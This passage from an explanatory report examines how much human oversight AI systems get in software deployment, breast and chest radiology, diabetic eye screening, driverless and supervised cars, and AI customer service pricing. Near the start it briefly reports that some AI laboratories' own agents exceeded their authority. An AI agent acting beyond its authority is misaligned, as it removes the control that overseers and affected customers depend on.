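Customers can also push developers towards more human involvement. The technology news site VentureBeat surveys organisations about whether they let AI agents change live software or systems after automated tests alone. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that the share of agent-using organisations that allowed this or planned to within a year fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August, while the share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

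The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom about 118 worked at organisations that use agents. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points on the 56%. The respondents were volunteers from VentureBeat's readers and panel members, and different people answered each month. More of them had the final say on buying AI in August (53%) than in July (44%), but the fall was even larger within that group, from 88% to 61%. The survey is reasonable evidence of growing caution among these respondents, but not of a change of that size across all businesses.

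Plumb doesn't identify a cause, but one possible reason is that automated tests miss problems. Among respondents whose organisations test AI before release, 61% said that something had passed the tests and then caused a failure for customers in the past year. AI laboratories also tightened supervision that summer after some of their own agents exceeded their authority.

AI products can meet the demand for human approval of live changes while requesting fewer approvals during the work. A developer might let an agent edit and test code all afternoon, then review the result before it reaches customers. The reviewer then makes one decision with visible consequences instead of 100 small ones, but can't prevent harm that has already happened. A proper review also takes time, and the survey shows little sign of a new commitment to providing it. In August, 30% of respondents expected human review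 to be their fastest-growing investment in AI reliability, compared with 31% in July.

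## What have comparisons in medicine found?

In a large breast-screening trial, radiologists found more cancers with 44% less reading when AI decided how many radiologists looked at each scan. But showing AI predictions to radiologists reading chest X-rays didn't improve their average accuracy. In a 2024 trial, doctors with a language model diagnosed written cases little better than doctors without one. The way people and AI divided the work probably explains part of the difference in results, but the tasks and measures also differed. The screening trial counted cancers in real patients, while the other two studies scored doctors on old scans or test cases, where nobody's treatment depended on the answer.

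### Letting AI decide how many radiologists look

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram (breast X-ray) in Sweden's screening programme. For the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to AI-supported reading. Lund University says the AI gave each scan a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read scans with a low or intermediate score, and two read those with a high score, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

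*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the scans in the AI group went to a single radiologist. Scans therefore had an average of 1.1 readings instead of two, a 45% reduction, which is close to the 44.2% in the trial's results. This is a form of routing, but a person read the scans on both routes, so no woman got the all-clear from AI alone.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews the trial's three main analyses. The key results are:

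| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who got a correct all-clear | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports that the rate was 12% lower with AI (95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher). The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported reading would pass if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. It passed, but the trial doesn't show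 that AI reduces interval cancers.

It is also unclear how many of the extra cancers needed to be found. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but the rate of interval cancers was only 0.2 per 1,000 lower. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have been found later or never caused harm. Finding a harmless cancer raises the share of cancers caught by screening as much as finding a dangerous one does. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89), which is encouraging, but the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

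MASAI compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who didn't, so it can't show whether AI alone would have done as well. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to testing that. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI plus one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2% fewer. Both results met the study's standard for being no worse than two radiologists. Even in the AI-alone comparison, radiologists discussed the flagged scans before calling anyone back.

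### Would anyone miss the second look?

Germany's PRAIM study was much larger than MASAI but not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each scan, and each could choose whether to use the AI software for it. The software tagged more than half of the scans as normal. If a radiologist judged a scan clear but the AI rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert showed them where to look again.

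In a study by Eisemann and colleagues, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, after statistical adjustment, and called back about the same number of women for more tests. The adjustment matters because some radiologists used the AI software for scans tagged as normal and switched to their usual software for the rest. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without, and radiologists called back more women in the AI group. The researchers changed their planned analysis when they learned about this habit. Several checks supported the adjusted result, but it is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. The research team included staff of Vara, the company that makes the software.

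The results within the AI group show where human readers added most:

| Scans in the AI group | Women called back | Cancers found | Call-backs per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scans | 11,603 | 1,679 | 7 |
| Radiologist changed their mind after an alert | 541 | 204 | 3 |
| AI had tagged the scan as normal | 1,905 | 20 | 95 |

The alerts were an efficient way to find cancers that a radiologist had missed. Reading the 154,891 scans tagged as normal was much less productive. It found 20 cancers, but 1,885 women without cancer had to come back for tests.

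Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, call-backs 15% lower, and radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer scans to read. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how a screening programme weighs a missed cancer against about 94 false alarms and the cost of the readings. The calculation leaves out cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed, and it assumes radiologists would read the remaining scans just as well if they no longer saw the easy ones.

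### When the AI is wrong, or switched off

A single reader is a weaker safeguard if AI mistakes also mislead that reader. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. In another experiment, ten British screening readers working without an AI caught a median of 71% of the cancers it had missed, but only 39% when they could see its output.

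Both experiments included far more AI errors than would occur in a clinic, so they show that AI errors can mislead radiologists but not how often this matters in practice. MASAI's interval-cancer result suggests that such mistakes did not outweigh the benefits in that trial.

Doctors may also get worse at working without AI. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In one randomised trial, AI that highlighted possible growths raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. But at four Polish centres, doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

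This is some of the first direct evidence for the loss of skill that practitioners worry about. It is far from conclusive, because the researchers compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random. Margondai and colleagues add that the patients differed between the periods and that other measures of the doctors' performance did not clearly decline.

### Why better predictions didn't help radiologists

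Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to assess old chest X-rays. Depending on the case, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone or with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers scored the answers against the combined opinion of five experienced radiologists, so accuracy here means agreement with experts. The experiment doesn't show what happened to patients.

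The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average, and the radiologists took slightly longer. The clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, so they had useful information that the AI lacked. The best possible combination of their judgements with the AI's would have scored 0.88 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect answers score 1, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone.

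Agarwal and colleagues estimated how radiologists combined the two. In simplified form, using odds (the probability that disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent):

*log of final odds = 0.88 × log of own odds + 0.26 × strength of the AI's evidence*

The strength of the AI's evidence is the log of the ratio between the odds it predicts and the odds for an average patient. Radiologists gave this evidence a weight of 0.26, much less than they gave their own judgement. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own judgement, although both were based on the same X-ray.

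Suppose one patient in ten has a lung condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates a 60% chance of disease, while the AI predicts 30%. Since 30% is above the 10% average, the radiologist takes it as further evidence of disease and, with the weights above, raises the estimate to about 67%. But the AI's prediction already takes the shadow into account and is still lower than the radiologist's, so the radiologist should probably have lowered the estimate.

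If the radiologists' only mistake had been to give the AI's predictions too little weight, the predictions would still have helped them. But counting the same evidence twice can make radiologists less accurate than they would be without the AI. In the experiment, the predictions helped when they indicated with high confidence that disease was absent and did harm when they were uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

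### Giving each case to the AI or to the doctor

Because of these results, Agarwal and colleagues favour assigning most cases either to the AI alone or to a doctor working without it. When the AI predicted with high confidence that disease was absent, it did better alone than radiologists who saw its prediction. Radiologists did better without seeing the prediction when it was uncertain.

The researchers calculated the best way to split cases between radiologists and AI for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, assuming that a radiologist costs $10 per patient. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If it costs far more, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. This split would save about $4.90 per patient compared with having a radiologist read every X-ray, and improve decisions. The researchers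 based this on the experimental data and did not test it in a hospital.

The best split could change if radiologists learned to use AI better. If they reasoned perfectly, many more cases should go to a doctor with AI, and 48% of the radiologists already did better on average when they used AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) studied an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs and found that radiologists still differed widely in how they used it after years of practice. A single rule for everyone might therefore waste the skills of those who use AI well.

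The gains from a better split of cases may also be modest. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) reanalysed data from 159 of Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists. For each case, its method chose the AI, the radiologist or both together. When radiologists' time was assumed to be free, this raised the average score by 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. As the assumed cost of their time rose, the method eventually gave every case to the AI.

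Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, propose a simpler way to find the split. Suppose the AI gives a probability *x* that a statement is true, and its probabilities are calibrated. Following the AI is then right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. If *V(x)* is the share of such cases that people get right when they see the AI's probability, the system should automate a case whenever:

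*max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)*

For example, if the AI is 95% sure and people who see that figure are right only 88% of the time, the AI should decide. The researchers tested the method by having online participants check facts. It predicted the accuracy of five different designs to within 1.6 percentage points. The best design automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the rest. Showing people the AI's probability for those cases added almost nothing.

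The same method can estimate the effect of a newer AI without another experiment. With GPT-5.6 Sol in place of GPT-4o, the best design still gave some cases to people but was barely more accurate than full automation. This result may not apply to medicine because it comes from fact-checking, where the participants had no equivalent of a patient's clinical history.

Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers on the chest X-ray experiment, and the physician Eric Topol want a similar division of work in hospitals. Their editorial, summarised by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), calls for separate roles for AI and radiologists. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* describes one of their models, in which AI handles some scans, radiologists handle others, and they work together on the rest.

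### Language models and written cases

Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when a doctor can easily check its output. A radiologist can look again at a marked spot on a mammogram, but checking a proposed diagnosis may take as much thought as making one. This hypothesis fits the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, who gave 50 doctors six difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4, 74% for doctors without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The difference between the two groups of doctors could easily be due to chance.

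The trial is now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4 is several generations old and the doctors had no special training in using it. It is often cited, though, as evidence that doctors waste good AI advice. In another trial, published in 2025, Goh and colleagues asked 92 doctors to decide how to treat patients in written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone.

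*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett et al., 2025) tested a new arrangement in which the doctor and the AI each made their own diagnosis, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Doctors scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, compared with 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from either group that used AI. The arrangement helped the doctors, but there was no sign that they did better than the AI alone.

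AI errors can mislead even doctors who have had training on AI. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. The researchers put serious errors into the AI's suggestions on three of six written cases, and doctors who received those suggestions reasoned less accurately than doctors who received the original ones. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course reduced the harm.

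Comparisons can also be unfair to doctors. Margondai and colleagues discuss a 2025 preprint in which a Microsoft AI system diagnosed at least 80% of 304 unusually difficult published cases, while 21 doctors averaged 20%. The doctors were generalists and could not use search engines or consult colleagues.

Results from real clinics are rarer. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom and colleagues compared almost 40,000 patient visits in Kenya, where some clinicians had an AI assistant that warned them about possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the assistant. But the share of patients who said they felt better did not clearly differ between the two groups. OpenAI, whose model the assistant used, took part in the study.

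### An eye test without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina at the back of the eye, and regular tests can find the damage before a patient loses sight. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, the first AI system that could make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph both eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months.

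The evidence for the authorisation came from a trial of 900 people with diabetes. According to Sánchez, the system correctly identified 87.2% of those with the disease and 90.7% of those without it. The targets set before the trial were 85% and 82.5%. The researchers compared the system's results with those of a specialist reading centre that had more detailed images, which is a harder test than comparison with an ordinary doctor.

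If 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the system would refer about 87 of them and miss 13. It would also refer about 84 people who don't have it. An eye specialist would find that those 84 are healthy. In practice, only the all-clear is fully automated, so nobody would check the 13 until their next test.

If the photographs are clear, the software gives the patient either a referral or an all-clear, even when the disease is borderline. If they are too poor to analyse, it prompts the staff to retake them, if necessary after giving the patient drops to widen the pupils. If that fails, the patient should see a specialist.

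The manufacturer, Digital Diagnostics, says it accepts liability for the system's performance and carries malpractice insurance. This removes one reason for a clinic to have a doctor check every result. The clinic still has to use the system as directed and arrange care for patients who need it.

The trial measured accuracy but did not track whether patients kept their sight. In a later trial, Wolf and colleagues (2024) studied whether people got tested. They randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an AI test at their diabetes clinic or a referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the AI group completed an eye exam within six months, compared with 22% of those referred. A test that misses some disease can still be a large improvement when many patients would otherwise go untested.

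### What payment and clearance reward

Since 2021, clinics in the United States have been able to bill for an autonomous eye test under its own payment code, separate from the codes for photographs that a person interprets. A family doctor's clinic can therefore be paid for a test that would otherwise need a specialist.

Radiologists usually earn the same fee for reading a scan with or without AI, so a hospital has to recover the cost of an assistive tool in other ways, such as through faster work. If an AI replaced the radiologist, the hospital could lose the fee for the doctor's interpretation unless insurers agreed to pay for the automated result. A public screening programme with a fixed budget has a more direct reason to adopt the MASAI design, because it can use the time saved to screen more women.

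Paying extra for computer assistance doesn't guarantee better care. From the early 2000s, Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people, paid clinics extra for using an earlier kind of computer-aided detection in mammography, whether or not it helped. The software became common, but in 2015 Lehman and colleagues compared more than 600,000 mammograms and found that it had not improved radiologists' accuracy.

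Regulation has generally made assistive products easier to bring to market. A developer can often get FDA clearance by showing that its tool is similar to an existing one, sometimes using only old scans. Agarwal and colleagues note that the tools the FDA has approved for clinical decisions typically support a clinician. The route to market is hardest for the first autonomous product of its kind. The developer of IDx-DR had to run a new trial in the type of clinic that would use it, but its authorisation created a new category of device, so later competitors could seek clearance by comparing their products with IDx-DR.

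Having a clinician make the final decision is a poor substitute for testing the software. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had tested it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, which made it hard for them to notice how badly the model performed overall.

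Professional rules can also keep people in the loop. Germany's binding screening guideline requires two radiologists to read every mammogram, so a clinic can't let AI clear the scans tagged as normal, even if further studies confirm PRAIM's calculation. Eisemann and colleagues want guidelines to specify when AI-supported reading can replace double reading. Even if AI took over much of the reading, hospitals would still need radiologists. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* points out that they spend most of their time on tasks other than diagnosis, such as talking to patients and other clinicians.

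## What does driving show about supervised and driverless systems?

Driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. There is much less evidence that a car is safer when it drives itself while its owner watches. Nobody has fairly compared driverless and supervised cars, because they use different roads and equipment, and companies report their crashes differently.

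The industry grades driving automation on a scale that runs up to Level 5. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, explains the levels in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). With a Level 2 system, the driver must stay alert and ready to take over at all times. Level 3 cars, which are very rare, let the driver stop watching until the car signals them to take over. A Level 4 car drives itself without supervision, but only under certain conditions, such as within one city. Level 5 cars, which could drive themselves under all conditions, don't exist yet. By the causal test in the first section, the driver of a Level 2 car is on the loop, since the car keeps driving if the driver does nothing.

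### Why Google gave up a supervised car

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. In about 2012 it was working on software that would drive on motorways while the owner watched. Reuters' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature* reports that John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said the company had seen this as a quick way to get to market.

Google recruited dozens of employees with long commutes to try the system, which it called AutoPilot. Crider (2020) reports that they could take their hands off the wheel but had to pay attention at all times, and that a camera in the car recorded them. The recordings showed people texting, putting on make-up and napping at up to 56 mph. Business Insider reports that Google shut the project down after one employee fell asleep at about 55 mph. The trial lasted only a few weeks, according to Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People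 To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech*, and in 2013 the company turned to driverless cars.

Krafcik explained that the better a driver-assistance system gets, "the more likely humans would be to trust it too much". This could make a better system more dangerous. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and an alert driver catches 99% of them, so one gets through every 100,000 miles. A better version makes a mistake only every 10,000 miles, but its driver has relaxed and catches 80%. One mistake now gets through every 50,000 miles, twice as often. The improvement makes the car safer only if the driver still catches more than 90%.

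This is the company's own account, and Waymo now sells the driverless alternative. It gives no crash rates, so it doesn't show that the employees were in more danger than on an ordinary commute. But they knew about the rules and the camera, and some still stopped watching the road within weeks. Owners with nobody checking on them would probably do no better, although many newer cars warn drivers who look away.

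### What each business rewards

A company can sell Level 2 software as soon as drivers find it useful, because the owner is there to catch its mistakes and usually remains responsible for the driving. The company also doesn't have to run a taxi service in each new city. Tesla's supervised system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), has covered more than 16 billion km, according to company figures in the Russian news report *5 млн км без единой аварии, в 7 раз безопаснее человека* (2026).

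A robotaxi company saves nothing on wages until the car can run with no staff on board. With a safety driver, it pays for the driver as well as the sensors and software, so each ride costs more than an ordinary taxi ride. Removing the driver can save a lot. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that in February 2026 about 70 remote-assistance agents were on duty at any time, for over 400,000 rides a week. That is less than two minutes of an agent's time per ride. At an illustrative wage of $25 an hour, that time costs about 74 cents, while a driver who spends half an hour on the ride costs $12.50. Waymo also has to pay people to clean, charge and repair the cars.

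A company that sells Level 2 software therefore gains from every improvement that makes driving more pleasant, even if the owner still has to watch the road. It may also hesitate to add strict attention checks that annoy customers. A robotaxi company gains little until its cars can handle almost everything they meet, so it has a reason to start in a small area and make the software reliable there.

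Tesla plans to combine the two businesses. It may let owners use their cars without supervision from the second quarter of 2027, but only within a network it manages and in areas where its robotaxis already operate, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026). Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026) reports that Tesla has also invited some customers to buy the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, for $29,990 plus $299 a month. Its owner can't take over the driving, so Tesla can't rely on them to catch the software's mistakes.

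### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area up to June 2026. The benchmark for human drivers comes from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas. It excludes motorways and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo counts its cars' crashes regardless of who was at fault.

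| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The intervals are calculated from the numbers of Waymo crashes that these rates and reductions imply, which are about 3, 183 and 80. They account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not for uncertainty in the human benchmark. For example, about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

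Waymo's benchmark includes drunk and tired drivers and people in old cars. It shows how Waymo compares with current traffic, but a sober, attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat. In a study with Waymo, the reinsurer Swiss Re partly addressed this by using insurance claims for people driving recent models, and found about 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo over 25.3 million miles. Waymo's benchmark also doesn't adjust for time of day, although crashes are more common late at night.

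IIHS independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers, using crashes from 2021 to 2024. Companies must report even minor crashes of self-driving cars, so the researchers read 736 reports from several companies and judged that people would probably have told the police about only 22% of the crashes. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. Its rate per mile was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. Its overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

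The IIHS result depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes people would report, and it covers older versions of Waymo's software. But its estimate for injury crashes is almost the same as Waymo's, which makes it less likely that Waymo's estimate is a product of the company's method.

Deaths are still too rare to compare separately. At the US average of about one road death per 80 million miles, human drivers would have had between three and four deaths over the distance Waymo covered.

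Crash averages can also hide a fault that all the cars share. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Unlike one driver's misreading of a road sign, a software fault can affect the whole fleet until the company fixes it.

### Cars that need a watching driver

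Level 2 systems have a weaker record. IIHS warns that supervising them is monotonous and tires drivers' attention, and that many drivers trust the technology too much, a form of automation bias. In 2024 it rated how well 14 such systems keep drivers attentive and prevent misuse, and gave 11 of them, including both Tesla systems it tested, its lowest rating, "poor".

That year, IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, also studied crashes and insurance claims for Nissan and BMW cars. They found little evidence that partial automation prevented crashes that simpler features, such as automatic emergency braking, didn't already prevent. Partial automation may therefore be mainly a convenience, though the study covered only two makers' older systems, and newer ones may perform differently.

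The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, investigated Autopilot, Tesla's more basic system. In April 2024 it reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. It concluded that Tesla's checks on driver attention were too weak for what Autopilot allowed drivers to do. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen those checks.

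*5 млн км без единой аварии, в 7 раз безопаснее человека* reports that, by Tesla's own figures, driving with FSD is seven times safer than human driving. The comparison is between a driver using FSD and a driver without it, so every mistake the driver catches counts in FSD's favour. Drivers may also take over when the road gets difficult, which would leave FSD with the easier miles. The figure therefore doesn't show how safe the software would be without a driver, or how much of the difference comes from the software.

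Critics read the crash data less favourably. Motorhead (2026) counts 950 airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems between January and September 2026 in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*. The number rose 186% from a year earlier on city roads and 160% on motorways. Motorhead says crashes rose faster than miles driven. However, city driving, which is more complex than motorway driving, also grew from 36% to 42% of FSD's mileage, so the overall crash rate could rise even if the software didn't get worse.

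### Tesla's robotaxis in late 2026

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car. *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* (Jacobs, 2026) reports nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, or one every 55,000 miles. The article compares this with one every 200,000 miles for human drivers, including an estimate of unreported crashes.

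That comparison is unfair to Tesla because robotaxi companies have to report many minor crashes that human drivers wouldn't. IIHS found that only 22% of other companies' reported crashes were serious enough for the police. At that share, about two of Tesla's nine crashes would have been that serious, or one every 250,000 miles. Tesla's share may be higher, because a 2025 rule change removed some minor incidents from the reports. Nine crashes are too few for a reliable rate, and the reports don't show how many more there would have been without the monitors.

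Tesla removed the monitors from most of its service in the summer of 2026. Engadget's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026) reports that a volunteer-run tracker followed 170 Austin rides over two weeks in August and found that none had a supervisor in the car. By October the service covered parts of six metropolitan areas, mostly on low-speed routes. In a seventh market, the Bay Area, California's rules still require a safety driver. The Cybercab began carrying the public in Austin in September and in Dallas in November.

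In its first robotaxi safety report, Tesla said that its cars had driven 5 million km (3.1 million miles) by 18 October without an injury or an airbag deployment. It estimated that human drivers would have had nine injuries and four airbag crashes over the same distance. If that estimate is right, human drivers would have only about a 2% chance of driving that far without an airbag crash, so the result is encouraging. But Waymo's record covers almost 90 times the distance, and Tesla's is short enough to be compatible with an airbag-crash rate three-quarters as high as the human one.

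Tesla had 1,507 vehicles registered for driverless use in Texas on 17 November, compared with Waymo's 1,321, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). A registered car isn't necessarily carrying passengers, so these numbers don't show which service is larger.

### Why the two designs can't be compared directly

Differences in roads, vehicles and reporting prevent a direct comparison of supervised and driverless cars. Owners use Level 2 systems on motorways and in places that no robotaxi serves, while Waymo's crash comparison covers only ordinary streets in a few cities with little snow. Waymo's cars carry sensors that most private cars lack. Companies don't have to publish their mileage, and only Waymo gave IIHS researchers enough information to calculate a crash rate.

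The published figures also compare Waymo's driverless cars and Tesla's supervised cars with people driving alone. They don't show whether a supervisor would make a Waymo safer, or whether a Tesla would be more dangerous without one.

A company could compare supervised and driverless systems by running identical cars on the same routes and choosing at random which of them have a supervisor. The supervisors would need to be ordinary car owners. IIHS attributes 25 of Waymo's 89 police-reportable crashes to supervised driving, but the supervisors were trained test drivers, whose behavior is a poor guide to how a tired commuter would behave.

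### The people behind a driverless car

A driverless robotaxi still depends on people elsewhere. The office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, who investigated the industry in 2026, published letters in which companies describe what their remote staff can do. Waymo's agents answer questions from the software, such as how to get round an obstacle or whether a car needs cleaning, but don't watch the cars continuously. The car keeps control while it waits, usually resolves the question before an answer arrives, and can reject the advice. A specially trained team can also move a stopped car forward at 2 mph to get it out of a traffic lane, but Waymo said it had done this only in training.

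Other companies give their staff more control over the car. May Mobility's staff can approve manoeuvres outside the car's usual limits, which puts them in the loop for those decisions. Tesla's staff can change a car's route and, as a last resort, drive it remotely at up to 10 mph. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports two crashes that happened while a remote operator was driving. One car went up a kerb and hit a metal fence, and the other hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. Both cars had a safety monitor on board and no passengers.

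Nobody outside the companies knows how often the cars need help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies he asked refused to say. Waymo told him only that requests per mile have fallen. Its 70 agents would be enough for fairly frequent help. In February 2026 its cars drove about 340 miles for every hour an agent was on duty, so if each agent could answer a request every two minutes, the team could handle one for every 11 miles driven. The actual rate of requests may be far lower.

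Remote staff can introduce errors as well as correct them. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote staff member. The senator's office says this casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Although this is a single incident, it shows that the car's own checks don't always stop a human mistake.

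The senator's office also objects to the signal delay between the cars and Waymo's agents, about half of whom work in the Philippines. The typical one-way delay is 250 milliseconds from abroad and 150 from within the United States. The delay would matter a great deal if agents steered the cars, but it matters much less when they give advice, because the car does its own emergency braking.

Waymo's arrangement is closest to the routing design from the first section and has the same weakness, because mistaking a closed ramp for an open one doesn't trigger a request for help. To show how much these services depend on people, companies would need to publish the number of help requests per mile, how often human advice changed what the car did, and how often that advice was wrong.

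## What happened when customer service and job interviews were automated?

Companies that sell customer service software have usually charged per seat, meaning a fee for each employee who uses it. AI that does those employees' work can reduce the number of seats they sell. Stripe, a payments company that handles billing for the software company Intercom, gives the example of Fin, the AI agent Intercom launched in 2023. Fin might eventually let a business with 1,000 service employees manage with 200, so under per-seat pricing Intercom would earn less as Fin improved. Intercom therefore charges $0.99 for each conversation Fin resolves, a form of outcome-based pricing.

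Suppose a seat costs $100 a month and a business cuts its staff from 1,000 to 200. Intercom loses $80,000 a month in seat fees. To earn that back, Fin would have to resolve about 80,800 conversations a month, or 101 for each employee who left. That is about five per working day, far fewer than most chat workers handle, so at these prices Intercom earns more by replacing the employees than by selling them software. In an interview reproduced in Sacra's *From Seats to Per-Resolution Pricing*, Intercom's founders accept that they may have to "cannibalize a little bit of our seat business".

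### When giving up counts as a resolution

Sacra's *Intercom monetizes AI per resolution* puts the cost of having a person resolve a case at roughly $10 to $15. Sacra researches companies for investors, and this is a rough estimate, but it is good enough for an example. Suppose 1,000 customers contact a business, a person costs $12 per case, and Fin answers everyone first:

| What the customer does | Customers | Cost to the business |
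|---|---|---|
| Confirms that the answer helped | 200 | $198 |
| Leaves without a word, problem solved | 300 | $297 |
| Leaves without a word, having given up | 100 | $99 |
| Asks for a person | 400 | $4,800 |

The total is $5,394, compared with $12,000 if people had handled everything. Fin's resolution rate would be 60%, although it helped only 50% of customers. Intercom counts an "assumed resolution" when a customer leaves after Fin's last answer without requesting more help, but it can't tell whether that customer was satisfied. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* describes a stricter rule, under which Intercom charges only if the customer confirms that the answer worked.

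The business still saves $6,606 in this example, so automation pays unless each customer who gave up costs the business more than about $66. A shop might accept that risk over a $20 T-shirt, but a bank could lose far more if a customer closes their account.

Intercom charges a business $0.99 whether its AI helps a customer or the customer gives up, and nothing for most customers who ask for a person. This gives Intercom a reason to make human agents hard to reach, though a business that noticed could cancel. *Intercom Fin AI Pricing Explained*, by its competitor My AskAI, says that Intercom now also charges for some planned handovers to a person, which would weaken this incentive.

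The $0.99 price is also less than a tenth of Sacra's lowest estimate for the cost of human handling. At that price, most of the saving goes to the business that buys the AI, although investors may hope that AI companies will capture labour budgets.

### An assistant for support agents

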